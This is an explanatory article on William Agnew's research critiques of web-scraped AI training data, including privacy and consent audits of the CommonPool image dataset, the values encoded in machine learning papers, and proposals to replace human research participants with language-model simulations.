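# William Agnew's critiques of AI data practices and dominant AI framings

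## Who William Agnew is and what the three critiques share

William Agnew is an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the founder of Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation of queer people who work in AI. Agnew's work is mostly about the people whose words, pictures and opinions go into AI systems, and how little say they usually have. It has contributed to three critiques. The first is that developers train models on material copied from the web without asking the people who made it or who appear in it. The second is that a language model cannot replace the people researchers and companies would otherwise consult. The third is that accounts of AI risk should not put human extinction ahead of damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination and surveillance.

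### From robotics to AI ethics

Agnew studied discrete mathematics at Georgia Tech and in 2017 began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Washington, under the roboticist Siddhartha Srinivasa. Agnew's early work was ordinary robotics. A robot picking up an unfamiliar object often sees only part of it because something else blocks the view. The dissertation, *AI Ethics and Critique for Robotics* (2023), includes a system that fills in the hidden part by assuming the object is in one piece and was standing stably before the robot touched it. Agnew and colleagues reported that this raised success at handling unfamiliar objects by 42% over the reconstruction method they built on.

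The later chapters, by contrast, examine stereotypes in a robot's behaviour, document a large body of web text, and trace computer vision papers to the surveillance patents that draw on them. In the abstract, Agnew argues that the communities an AI system affects must lead any assessment of it, and says the ethics research shaped which technical problems seemed worth working on.

Agnew has also worked in the industry. Agnew's CV lists an internship at Google Research in 2021, a student researcher position there in 2022, and an internship at DeepMind in London later in 2022 on AI ethics and the social study of technology. Agnew began the postdoctoral fellowship at Carnegie Mellon in 2023, and Agnew's website still listed it as the current post in June 2026.

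Almost all of the research has several authors, and Agnew did not lead all of it. Agnew is first author of *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), on replacing human participants with language models, and of an audit of audio datasets from the same year. Jesse Dodge is first author of the study of web text in the dissertation, and Shivani Kapania is first author of a 2024 paper on language models as interview subjects. The case study of Queer in AI is the collective work of its organisers. Agnew's curriculum vitae lists Agnew as its first author, but the paper lists Agnew well down among more than forty people.

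### Training data and human participants

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from existing text to produce new text in answer to a prompt. To collect this text, developers start with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. They remove menus and duplicates, then filter out pages they consider spam or offensive. The result is called a web-scraped dataset.

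A language model learns by predicting the next word in a stretch of text, an enormous number of times. Each time, it assigns a probability to every candidate word, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have been slightly more probable. By the end, those numbers encode grammar, facts and writing styles, as well as the prejudices in the text and, occasionally, a passage that the model can reproduce word for word. Many image systems learn from captioned pictures, which developers gather from the web in much the same way.

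No one technically needs to ask a page's author for permission at any point. A person can be in the dataset because she kept a blog, or because somebody else wrote about her.

A human participant is a person who gives information or feedback to a study or to the development of a technology. A participant in a psychology experiment might fill in a questionnaire. At an AI company, a participant might test a prototype or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Developers then train the model towards the answers people preferred. University researchers normally need a participant's agreement beforehand, and an ethics board often reviews the plan. Someone whose forum post is used to train an AI system has also contributed to it, but nobody recruited her, paid her or told her about it.

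### Queer in AI

Agnew's website dates the founding of Queer in AI to 2018, though his dissertation uses the word "co-founding". The group had already held an informal meetup at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2017. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Queer In AI*, counted about 870 members in more than 47 countries. The group had a president and officers for its first two years. The organisers then gave up the hierarchy because they thought that no small group could represent all queer people and that prominent activists attract harassment. Most decisions are now made in open channels on the messaging platform Slack, where any member can read and join the discussion. At the time of the case study, only four of the 49 active channels were private, and those handled personal information.

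Much of the work is practical. Between 2020 and early 2023, the group helped 160 people pay for graduate school applications. It has also pressed publishers to correct the names of transgender authors on old papers and built a tool that checks citations for names an author no longer uses.

Ovalle and colleagues give several examples of why such a group cares so much about datasets. Computer vision researchers have tried to infer people's sexuality from their faces. Surveillance of dating apps has outed people. Some language models were trained on data that contained hate speech but had queer words censored, which makes moderation and search tools built on these models more likely to treat queer content as suspect. In that last case the harm comes partly from the filtering, so omitting data about people can harm them, just as collecting it can.

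Being counted can help or harm people. The organisers criticise the US National Science Foundation for delaying the collection of data on scientists' sexual orientation, because without numbers nobody can show that queer scientists are missing. Yet they also tell conferences to collect as little personal information as possible. The two demands are compatible if the concern is who controls the data. Agnew framed the issue that way in Carnegie Mellon University's *How Should AI Depict Marginalized Communities?*, saying of those communities, "They don't want companies to decide how they are represented." Agnew also listed questions there for a dataset audit, a systematic inspection of what a dataset contains, including whether it is biased, whether it uses people's work without permission, and whether some communities would rather not be in it.

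The group is suspicious of consultation for the same reason. Ovalle and colleagues distinguish research that a community informs from research that it leads, and they object to companies that invite marginalised people to take part but keep all the control. This is the difference between representation, where a process takes account of people's needs and views, and inclusion, where they share power over it.

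The group's organisers admit that it does not fully meet its own standard. Taking part requires English and free time, and meetings suit European and American time zones. The group received roughly $97,000 in 2022, of which $78,000 was corporate sponsorship, much of it from large technology companies. Queer in AI did drop Google as a sponsor in 2021, jointly with the group Black in AI, at a cost of $20,000 a year.

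### The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research

All three critiques rest on the claim that machine learning's standards of good work are choices rather than neutral technical facts, and that these standards tend to leave out the people whom the technology affects. Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli had made a version of this argument in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), using the rise of deep learning as their example. The main evidence came from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021; final version 2022). Agnew and Dotan are among its six authors, all of whom contributed equally.

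The team took the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, which they considered the most prestigious of the long-running machine learning conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, over 3,500 sentences in total, and marked every value that a sentence promoted. A "value" is any property that people consider desirable in a thing of its kind, such as speed in an antelope. The annotators started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, to avoid overlooking these, and added other values as they found them. They also recorded how far each paper connected its work to a need in society and whether it discussed possible harm.

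Performance appeared most often, in 96% of the 100 papers. Generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) followed at 89%, then building on past work at 88%, quantitative evidence at 85%, efficiency at 84% and novelty at 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. About 68% named no societal need, and another 17% named one without explaining the connection. The remaining 15% justified the link, but the team rated only 4% as doing so rigorously. Ninety-eight papers did not mention any harm, including work on identifying people in images and on swapping faces. One mentioned the possibility of harm, and one discussed it.

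Pairs of annotators worked independently on 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a sentence expressed a value, but this overstates their reliability, because most values are absent from most sentences and annotators would often agree by chance. Kappa, a stricter measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.45 for the values in a paper, 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for negative impact. The counts for societal need and negative impact are therefore more reliable than the exact percentage for any one value, but the gaps between the top values and the ethical ones are far too large for annotator disagreement to explain.

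Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that the field defines its leading values in ways that concentrate power. Average accuracy, for example, gives every data point equal weight, which can hide failures on small groups. The demand for very large datasets favours whoever can afford to collect them. None of the 100 papers discussed whether the people in those datasets had consented to being included or even knew they were. The share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008/09 to 55% in 2018/19.

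This is the most contestable part of the paper. Agnew and co-authors point out that the papers they studied praised efficiency mainly as a way to build bigger systems, and that none offered evidence of it helping communities with few resources. But a method that needs less computing also helps a laboratory with one machine, whether or not the paper introducing it mentions this benefit. Agnew and co-authors also describe the corporate ties as "consistent with" values that centralise power, but this correlation does not establish that company money produced the values.

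Reading papers can reveal only so much. These 100 were picked as the most cited because they shape the field, so they are not a random sample of it. An author may worry a lot about surveillance and still leave it out, because space is short and reviewers reward benchmark results. The team reasonably treats that pressure as part of what it is measuring, but this makes the study much weaker evidence of what researchers privately believe than of what the community rewards. The text of a paper also can't show what happened when somebody used the method. Some of the papers were pure theory, and it is hard to know what a proof about gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting a model's numbers) should include about social harm. In its later checklist, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), NeurIPS acknowledges that many papers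 will be foundational and not tied to any application.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 study with new annotators reading full papers. The closest work is *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), which used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. In computer vision the prominent values were performance, generalisability and novelty, much as one would expect from the 2022 study. Other subfields differed, and across the AI subfields seven of the ten values became more common over the decade. The paper extends the 2022 study more than it tests it, because an abstract is a small part of a paper, the list of values is different, and Luca Soldaini, a co-author, has also published with Agnew. The 2022 team had also tried automatic detection, but warned readers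 not to rely on the results because most of the classifiers performed poorly.

Direct objections are rare. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, criticises a related argument by the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson. Data alone never determine which general rule is correct, so an algorithm needs further assumptions, and Johnson holds that these inevitably bring in social and political values. Sterkenburg considers some of this reasoning "too quick", since designers often choose assumptions for good reasons to do with getting the right answer. He nonetheless accepts that value judgements play a part when people build real systems. His criticism does not undermine the findings of Birhane and colleagues, which rest on what papers contain and not on a proof that algorithms must carry values.

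Other writers have relied heavily on the study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) presents the study's chart of values as a "red flag" about whether AI researchers will put people before performance. But the study covers papers published no later than 2019, so it is limited evidence about researchers now.

The rules changed soon afterwards. According to NeurIPS (2021), its organisers asked authors for a section on broader impact in 2020 and required a checklist covering societal impact, among other topics, in 2021. The figure of 98% describes the field before NeurIPS, its leading conference, made these requests, so it can't be taken as the current rate. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of one part of the field, found that authors seldom write ethics statements and often fail to engage with the ethics of their work when they do. It also criticises the NeurIPS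 checklist as tedious and says it never reaches a paper's readers.

Companies' own documents have a similar problem. Gohar (2026), in *Social Impacts Icml*, describes a study of 186 documents that developers released with their models and 248 evaluations by outsiders. In the abstract, listed by the research centre MCML, the team calls the developers' reporting on social impact sparse and often superficial, and finds it declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders cover bias more thoroughly, but they cannot report with authority on where the training data came from, because only the developer knows.

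## Collecting training data from the web without consent

Most of what outsiders know about training data comes from datasets that anyone can download. Agnew and several co-authors have focused on one of these, DataComp CommonPool, a web-scraped dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Samir Gadre and colleagues released it in April 2023 so that researchers could compare ways of selecting data for image models.

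### From a web page to a model

Suppose a designer posts a picture of her résumé on her own site in 2016, and someone else saves a copy to Pinterest. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, visits the Pinterest page and stores its code, which contains the image's address and often alt text, a short description for blind people who use screen readers. The CommonPool team searched Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022 for image addresses paired with alt text and downloaded the images. They discarded whatever their software classed as sexual or toxic, ran a program that marked the position of every face it found, and removed images that overlapped with those in their tests for finished models.

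They then published a table instead of the pictures. Each row gives an image's address, its alt text as a caption, and technical details such as its size. Anyone who wants the images runs a script that fetches each one from its host site, so every new user scrapes the web again. A developer would usually filter the collection and train a model on what was left. No one notifies the designer at any stage, and deleting her original post would not affect the Pinterest copy.

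By 2025 the DataComp datasets had more than two million downloads. It is unclear whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool. CommonPool overlaps substantially with its predecessor, LAION-5B, which supplied training data for Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen.

### The privacy audit

The designer is invented, but Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, found many real people in her position. In April 2025 the team downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% of the dataset. It still contained 12.8 million samples, so they used software to read any text inside the images and to flag names, addresses and identity numbers. Many of the flags were wrong because the software mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so the researchers counted only what they had confirmed by hand.

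In the CommonPool dataset, Agnew and his colleagues found credit cards with the security code visible, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and US states often make birth certificates public. One social security number was on a military document that its owner had apparently posted on social media. The copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so taking down the original would not have removed it.

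To estimate how many résumés CommonPool contains, the researchers searched a sample of one thousandth of it for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". The search returned 3,770 images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible, fake and irrelevant ones left 805. The researchers then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a LinkedIn profile or similar page matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. That left 168. Multiplying by 1,000 gives a best estimate of 168,000 for all of CommonPool.

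A different random sample would have given a slightly different count. For a count of 168, the typical variation is about its square root, 13. The team used a 95% interval and widened it because they were making several estimates at once. This gave a margin of about 32 on either side, which scales to a range of 136,000 to 200,000 for the full dataset. Their figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range. The real number of résumés is probably well above it, since the search missed some and the online check excluded anyone without a public profile. But the figure is for images, not people, and some résumés appeared on more than one site.

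Most of the 168 CVs gave contact details, and some listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The Internet Archive had records of some of the images, mostly from before 2022, when few applicants could have expected their CV to be used to train an image generator.

CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, but only those its face detector finds. The team ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It flagged faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none. The researchers confirmed 854 of these as human, and the rest were drawings or mistakes. Scaled up to the full dataset, the confirmed cases amount to about 109 million images (interval 100 to 119 million). This is the largest number in the audit, but many of the missed faces would be hard to recognise, because most occupy less than 400 square pixels (20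 by 20). Only 52 of the 854 came with a name.

The team also confirmed 22 samples that gave someone's full name and sexual orientation, a smaller finding that bears on Queer in AI's worry about outing. Eight came from news sites. One sample, which the team disguised in the paper, names a school student whom a reporter had interviewed about a queer event. The student presumably agreed to appear in a news story, but that is not consent to be included in training data.

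A model trained on a person's data may not reveal anything about them. Earlier researchers got Stable Diffusion and Imagen to reproduce some training images almost exactly, but Hong and colleagues did not test whether any model had memorised these résumés. The dataset itself is still a risk because anyone can search it.

### What counts as "publicly available"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has no general exemption for public material, although developers often defend web scraping by saying the material was already public. A photo that identifies someone is personal data wherever it appears, and whoever uses it needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. European regulators have applied these rules to Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from scraped photos.

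California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, but Hong and colleagues argue that a company training on billions of scraped items cannot claim this exemption for the dataset as a whole. Except for government records and widely distributed media, the definition requires the company to have a reasonable basis to believe that the person lawfully made the information public. California also excludes anything that people shared with a restricted audience. A crawler cannot tell a portfolio from a leaked file, or whether the person in a photograph posted it, and the company has not checked these things itself.

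This argument is persuasive for a passport scan but weaker for a newspaper photograph or a public blog, and Hong and colleagues accept that some of CommonPool is probably exempt. The statutes, as the team quotes them, don't specify whether a "reasonable basis" requires a judgement about each item or only a general belief about a type of site. The team also asks state legislatures to write an exclusion for indiscriminate scraping into the definition, which would be less necessary if the present wording were clear. The academics who compiled CommonPool are probably outside California's law, which covers only for-profit businesses.

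### How owners object

Privacy law protects the person in a picture, but whoever took or published it may also object to its use. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such objections in the English-captioned part of two smaller versions of CommonPool. In the larger version, 47.7 million of these images could still be downloaded, and 1.22 million of those had a copyright notice in the caption, the image itself or the file's metadata. Because the full dataset is 100 times as big, the team estimated that it has about 122 million images with copyright notices.

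Nearly nine in ten of those notices were in the hidden data. Copyright doesn't require a notice, so the number of notices is not the number of copyrighted images. A standard notice contains nothing about AI, but it makes it hard for a developer to claim they didn't know an image was copyrighted.

The team also labelled 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, about 11%, which implies an estimated 9 to 13% of CommonPool. One automatic detector was about 97% accurate on a standard test. On CommonPool, fewer than half of the images it flagged had a watermark, and it missed nearly half of the watermarked images, so a developer could not have relied on it to exclude them.

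Lee and colleagues then read the terms of service of only the 50 web domains that supplied the most images to the smallest English subset. About 60% of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping, nearly always without mentioning AI. The 50 domains account for about 45% of the subset, so the images from sites that forbid scraping make up roughly 27% of it. The study did not check the terms of the remaining sites or cover images with captions in other languages.

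Even for the top 50, the terms may be the wrong ones, because CommonPool's table gives the address of the image file but not of the page where it appeared, and many sites keep their image files on rented servers. For example, if a photographer stores images on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's terms for that storage can't be used to determine the photographer's wishes.

### Why robots.txt fails

A website can also post a robots.txt file specifying which parts of the site named crawlers may visit. Compliance is voluntary in the United States, but German law makes the file enforceable, with exceptions for scientific research. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, but CommonPool involves a second round of downloading.

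Common Crawl gathered the addresses between 2014 and 2022, and many sites have added rules against AI crawlers since. In the same 50 domains, Lee and colleagues found that 89% of images from sites whose robots.txt now names Common Crawl's crawler came from sites that bar it completely. But the addresses are already in the table, and a rule against Common Crawl's crawler does not apply to someone else who downloads CommonPool today. The download script ignores robots.txt. Even if it checked, a rule barring OpenAI's GPTBot by name would not apply, because the script does not identify itself as an AI crawler by default. Few sites bar every crawler, presumably because they want to appear in search results.

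The script skips an image if a refusal is attached to it, but a site's owner would have to add one to every file. Some sites have blocked the script instead. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample, 21% of the links failed, and in about a fifth of those cases the site had refused access, but the captions were still in the table.

### The people whom filters remove

The complaint so far has been about including people in datasets, but Agnew also co-wrote two audits that criticize removing them. The older one, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined C4, a collection of English text that Google engineers had made from one month of Common Crawl. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, a guide to how people make training data, the engineers dropped every page that contained any of some 400 words on a list of obscenities. Shutterstock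 staff had first drawn up the list to clean up search suggestions. A word list cannot distinguish abuse from people describing their own lives, and Dodge and colleagues found that this one removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minorities.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines a subtler filter on CommonPool. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Developers keep the highest-scoring 30% of pairs because they expect captions that fit their pictures to make better training data.

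The filter removed captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people more often than captions with other identity terms. Among 11,000 pictures with a single face, those that Amazon's software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The filter removed older women more often than older men, but young men more often than young women. Images from non-Western sites also had low pass rates. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, so filtering increased their share of the dataset.

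The study used software to guess people's gender, with only two options. It also does not establish why a group fared badly, since some groups' pictures may come from sites with poor captions. The results on race do not fit a simple pattern. Pictures that the team's method grouped as Asian passed least often, but those grouped as Black passed more often than those grouped as white.

These critics object on privacy grounds if a developer includes a queer person's photo in a dataset, and they object to the exclusion if a filter removes it. As with Queer in AI's two demands about counting people, part of this conflict goes away if the concern is who controls the data. But part of it remains. The obvious way to make a filter fairer to queer people is to keep more pictures of them, which adds names and faces of people whom exposure could hurt. Asking for consent first would not settle this either,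 because the people with the most reason to fear exposure would be the most likely to refuse, so a dataset built on consent could end up less representative than a scraped one.

Audio has similar problems, spread over many more small datasets. In *Sound Check*, Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 175 audio datasets and found that developers had scraped 36% of the music sets, 32% of the general sound sets and 24% of the speech sets. They conservatively estimated that 33% of the music sets, 35% of the general sound sets and 20% of the speech sets probably infringed copyright. These percentages count datasets rather than recordings, and more than half of the datasets appeared in only one of the papers reviewed. The team examined nine datasets more closely and found frequent bias against women and stereotypes about marginalised groups.

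### The case for the curators

CommonPool's curators warned in its documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". One of them, Gabriel Ilharco, had worked on the C4 audit with Agnew. The curators blurred faces by default and reported that this had little effect on model performance. But users can switch the blurring off, and the list of face positions makes it easy to cut the faces out. The curators said the dataset was for academic research and not for deployed products, although the table's licence allows commercial use. LAION-5B's developers had also advised against using it in deployed systems without careful checks, but companies built widely used products on it.

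In two 2025 cases, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, federal judges in California found that training on copyrighted books was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Lee and colleagues point out that the alleged use of pirated copies remained in dispute, so a developer may still be liable for how it got the data. Fair use is also a defence only against copyright claims, and a person whose face or résumé appears in a training image usually has a privacy complaint instead.

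Auditors can inspect only published datasets, so closed ones, which may be worse, escape criticism. In the audio review, developers had not released 61 of 77 proprietary datasets, often without giving a reason. Hong and colleagues concede that their audit might make developers more secretive, though they note that developers were secretive already. Because LAION-5B was open, a researcher was able to find images of child sexual abuse in it. Its developers then withdrew it in December 2023 and released a version without the known links in August 2024. This seems a better reason to make closed developers disclose more than to audit open ones less. CommonPool was still available in July 2025.

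### Permission and refusal

Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, works with a tool from the company Spawning that lets people search for their data and remove it. This opt-out system assumes that people agree unless they object. They must first suspect that their data is in the dataset and then find every copy, and deleting it does not affect copies others have already downloaded. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of its creators replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

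Both CommonPool teams prefer opt-in, where developers use only what people have offered. Mozilla's Common Voice does this with volunteers' recordings. For text, the Common Corpus has two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that are out of copyright or under permissive licences, although people who chose those licences did not necessarily agree to AI training. Opt-in is harder for images because nobody could ask for permission 12.8 billion times. It would mean smaller datasets or deals with whoever controls large collections, and a photo agency can agree to a deal without the consent of the people in its photos.

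The teams also propose weaker limits on scraping. Hong and colleagues want state attorneys general to enforce existing privacy law against companies that use such datasets, and want download tools to obey robots.txt at the time of download. Lee and colleagues ask curators to publish the address of the page each image appears on as well as the address of the image itself, which would take little effort and let users check the right terms. They also call for a single recognised way to signal data consent, because owners now express their objections through a mix of watermarks, notices, terms and robots.txt.

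Each of these depends on a government or a developer acting. *Technologies of Resistance to AI* (Agnew, McKee and colleagues, 2023) treats that dependence as a weakness. Agnew and his seven co-authors, all then at Google DeepMind, judge tools by whose agreement they need, how much skill they require, whether they work in time and how risky they are to use. Audits do poorly on the first criterion because the model's owner still has to act on the findings. The co-authors instead imagine people being able to remove or change data about themselves without needing the dataset owner's agreement.

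*Data Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Agnew, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to let people, without waiting for governments or companies to act, stop an LLM from drawing inferences from their writing. *Audio Data Defenses* (Barnett, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) addresses protection for music and speech.

Such a tool could keep a stalker from profiling someone's posts, but it could also keep an investigator from analysing a fraudster's emails. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be hard to separate from misuse, but nobody is in a position to make that distinction when a tool works without anyone's permission.

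## Replacing human research participants with language models

Language models trained on text scraped from the web can answer questions much as a person might, so some researchers and companies suggest using them in place of human participants. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) call this a substitution proposal and argue that better models would not solve its main problems.

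### The case for substitution

To simulate a survey, a researcher gives a language model a short description of a person, such as a 60-year-old churchgoing nurse in Ohio, then asks the survey question. Doing this with a thousand descriptions produces a thousand answers, which researchers often call a silicon sample. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real people from the American National Election Study. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the simulated answers correlated with real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. The economist John Horton ran language models through well-known economics experiments, including one on hiring under a minimum wage, and got results that broadly resembled those from human subjects.

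Proponents of replacing human participants with language models note that people cost money and get tired. Gilardi and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT could label text for about a thirtieth of what Mechanical Turk workers charge. Other proponents hope to add women or ethnic minorities to a dataset by describing them in a prompt. Aher and colleagues point out that a simulation could test things nobody should try on a real person, such as what to say to someone who is suicidal. Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously, and accept that cheap simulated participants would be especially useful to researchers without a large company's budget.

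To see what proponents wanted, the team started with eight prominent proposals and followed citations to reach 16 sources: 13 papers and technical reports, and three commercial products. They judged that ten favoured substitution, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen gave speed or scale as a motive, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned demographic diversity and six mentioned protecting participants from harm.

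The team chose these sources for their prominence, so the proportions don't describe the whole field. The sources also cover different activities. Four of the ten favourable ones are papers about AI development, where a model labels data or judges other models' output. One of them, *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), uses a model's feedback in training where developers would otherwise pay people to compare chatbot answers. That model applies written principles and doesn't simulate a person. Three more of the favourable sources are companies selling simulated users. The remaining nine of the sixteen sources are papers that tried LLMs as subjects in research on people. Three of these were clearly in favour, five were mixed and one was critical, so these researchers were more cautious than "ten out of sixteen" suggests.

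### Four practical obstacles

Agnew and colleagues begin with problems that better technology might fix. Language models make things up, and a simulated participant's invented answers look just like well-founded ones. Models also miss changes in public opinion that happen after their training ends. A model trained before 2018 would have missed the change in social media users' privacy concerns after the Cambridge Analytica scandal in March of that year.

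Models also imitate liberal, educated and well-off people better than they imitate people who are old, religious or widowed, partly because of biases in web-scraped data. Finally, psychologists measure reaction times, facial expressions and pupil size, and text is a poor substitute for these.

The first three problems weaken the arguments from speed, cost and diversity, which all assume that the simulated answers are accurate. They weaken the argument that simulation protects participants much less, because a researcher might accept a less accurate answer to avoid distressing someone.

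### How accurate the simulations are

The most detailed test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses the model Claude Opus 5.5. The team recruited 1,052 US adults, and an AI voice interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated all of it, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

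For each participant, the researchers built several simulations, each using different information, and always withheld the answer they wanted to predict. The table gives the share of General Social Survey answers that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
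| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation came fairly close to participants' own consistency, but simulation from demographics, the cheap and common method, hardly beat giving everyone the same answer. An earlier version of the study became known for reaching 85% of participants' own consistency, a figure that *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) repeats. On that scale the best simulation now scores about 92%. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%.

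The improvement came from asking people about themselves. Such a simulation can save a researcher from going back to the same people with more questions, but the researcher still has to recruit them first. In the economic games, no simulation predicted people's choices better than the sample average did.

A treatment effect is the difference an experiment makes to people's answers or behaviour. Across the five experiments, the effects in the best simulation correlated with the real ones at 0.92 but were typically 4.9 times too large. Correlation ignores scale, so it would be perfect even if every simulated effect were exactly five times the real one.

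A researcher who used the simulation to plan an experiment could recruit far too few people. Detecting a true shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the average with 80% probability takes roughly 400 people in each group. If the simulation inflated the effect 4.9 times, the researcher would conclude that about 17 were enough. Five experiments are also too few to establish much. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* summarises a larger comparison, which used GPT-4 to simulate 70 preregistered experiments and found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and actual effects after adjustment. This is good evidence that models can help predict which treatments will work best, but not that they can predict how well each will work.

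Researchers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on people's actual responses. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) lists two examples. Centaur's developers trained it on cognitive experiments. SOCRATES learned from individual answers in social experiments, and it matched the spread of answers in new studies 26% better than the model it started from. Park and colleagues reached 75.2% on the General Social Survey by fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers. An ordinary statistical method that also learned from other participants' answers reached 72.6% without a language model.

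### Tests on new questions

A model may do well on an old survey because its training data included the results. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by publicly registering their predictions in July, before anybody had answered the questions. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using that person's demographics and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026, and 1,161 residents later answered the real survey.

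The simulation was good at ranking questions by their average answer. Its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers. It was even better (0.88) at predicting which questions would divide city residents from county residents, and in which direction. It did poorly at predicting which questions would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08), but those groups differed so little on these mostly local matters that the differences found in two random halves of the real sample correlated at only 0.35.

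Individual estimates could be far off. The model predicted that 64% of people had opened a window in the past day, but the real figure was 37.5%. Bafna and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation to choose questions, not to estimate public opinion.

Pollsters have found similar errors. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that simulations by the Pew Research Center estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models did not help. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls had a typical error of 8.3 points across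 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight published the last two reports and sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

Repeating a simulation is a poor check on its accuracy. Jahn and colleagues generated 21 simulated datasets about plant-based meat and compared them with three human samples. According to *Consistently Wrong*, a summary of the work (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), the simulations became good at reproducing their own earlier results but not as good at reproducing people's.

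### Flattened groups

Simulated participants can give the right answer on average even when their individual answers are wrong. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared free-text answers from language models with answers from human participants. According to *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024), the models misrepresented certain groups, including visually impaired people, and erased differences within groups. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how developers train LLMs and doubt that newer versions will fix it.

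The problem is to be expected because web pages seldom state who wrote them, so a model that answers as a blind man may rely on what sighted people write about blindness. Training also favours likely words, which makes a typical answer more probable than an unusual one.

The results of Park and colleagues partly support Wang and colleagues. When the simulations used only demographics, their answers varied 70% as much as people's did, and GPT-4o, an older model, flattened answers less than Claude Opus 5.5. Adding interviews and survey answers raised the figure to 87%. Flattening therefore seems to depend heavily on how much a researcher knows about each person, and newer models don't necessarily flatten less.

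The same extra information made accuracy less uneven, reducing the gap between political groups from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2. That matched the gap in how consistently the participants themselves answered. Invented answers and poor coverage of minorities are therefore smaller obstacles than they were in 2024, at least for researchers who have already interviewed the people they simulate. Out-of-date opinions remain a problem, judging by the errors on newer polling questions. The lack of non-verbal measures also remains a problem, since these studies compared answers and choices, which suit text.

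### Power and participation

Agnew and colleagues would object to replacing human participants even with a model that predicted everyone's answers perfectly, because they think participation should do more than supply data. They draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on public planning, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which describes participation as a redistribution of power to people normally excluded from political and economic decisions. They base their two aims on this account, representation (responding to people's needs and views) and inclusion (sharing power with them).

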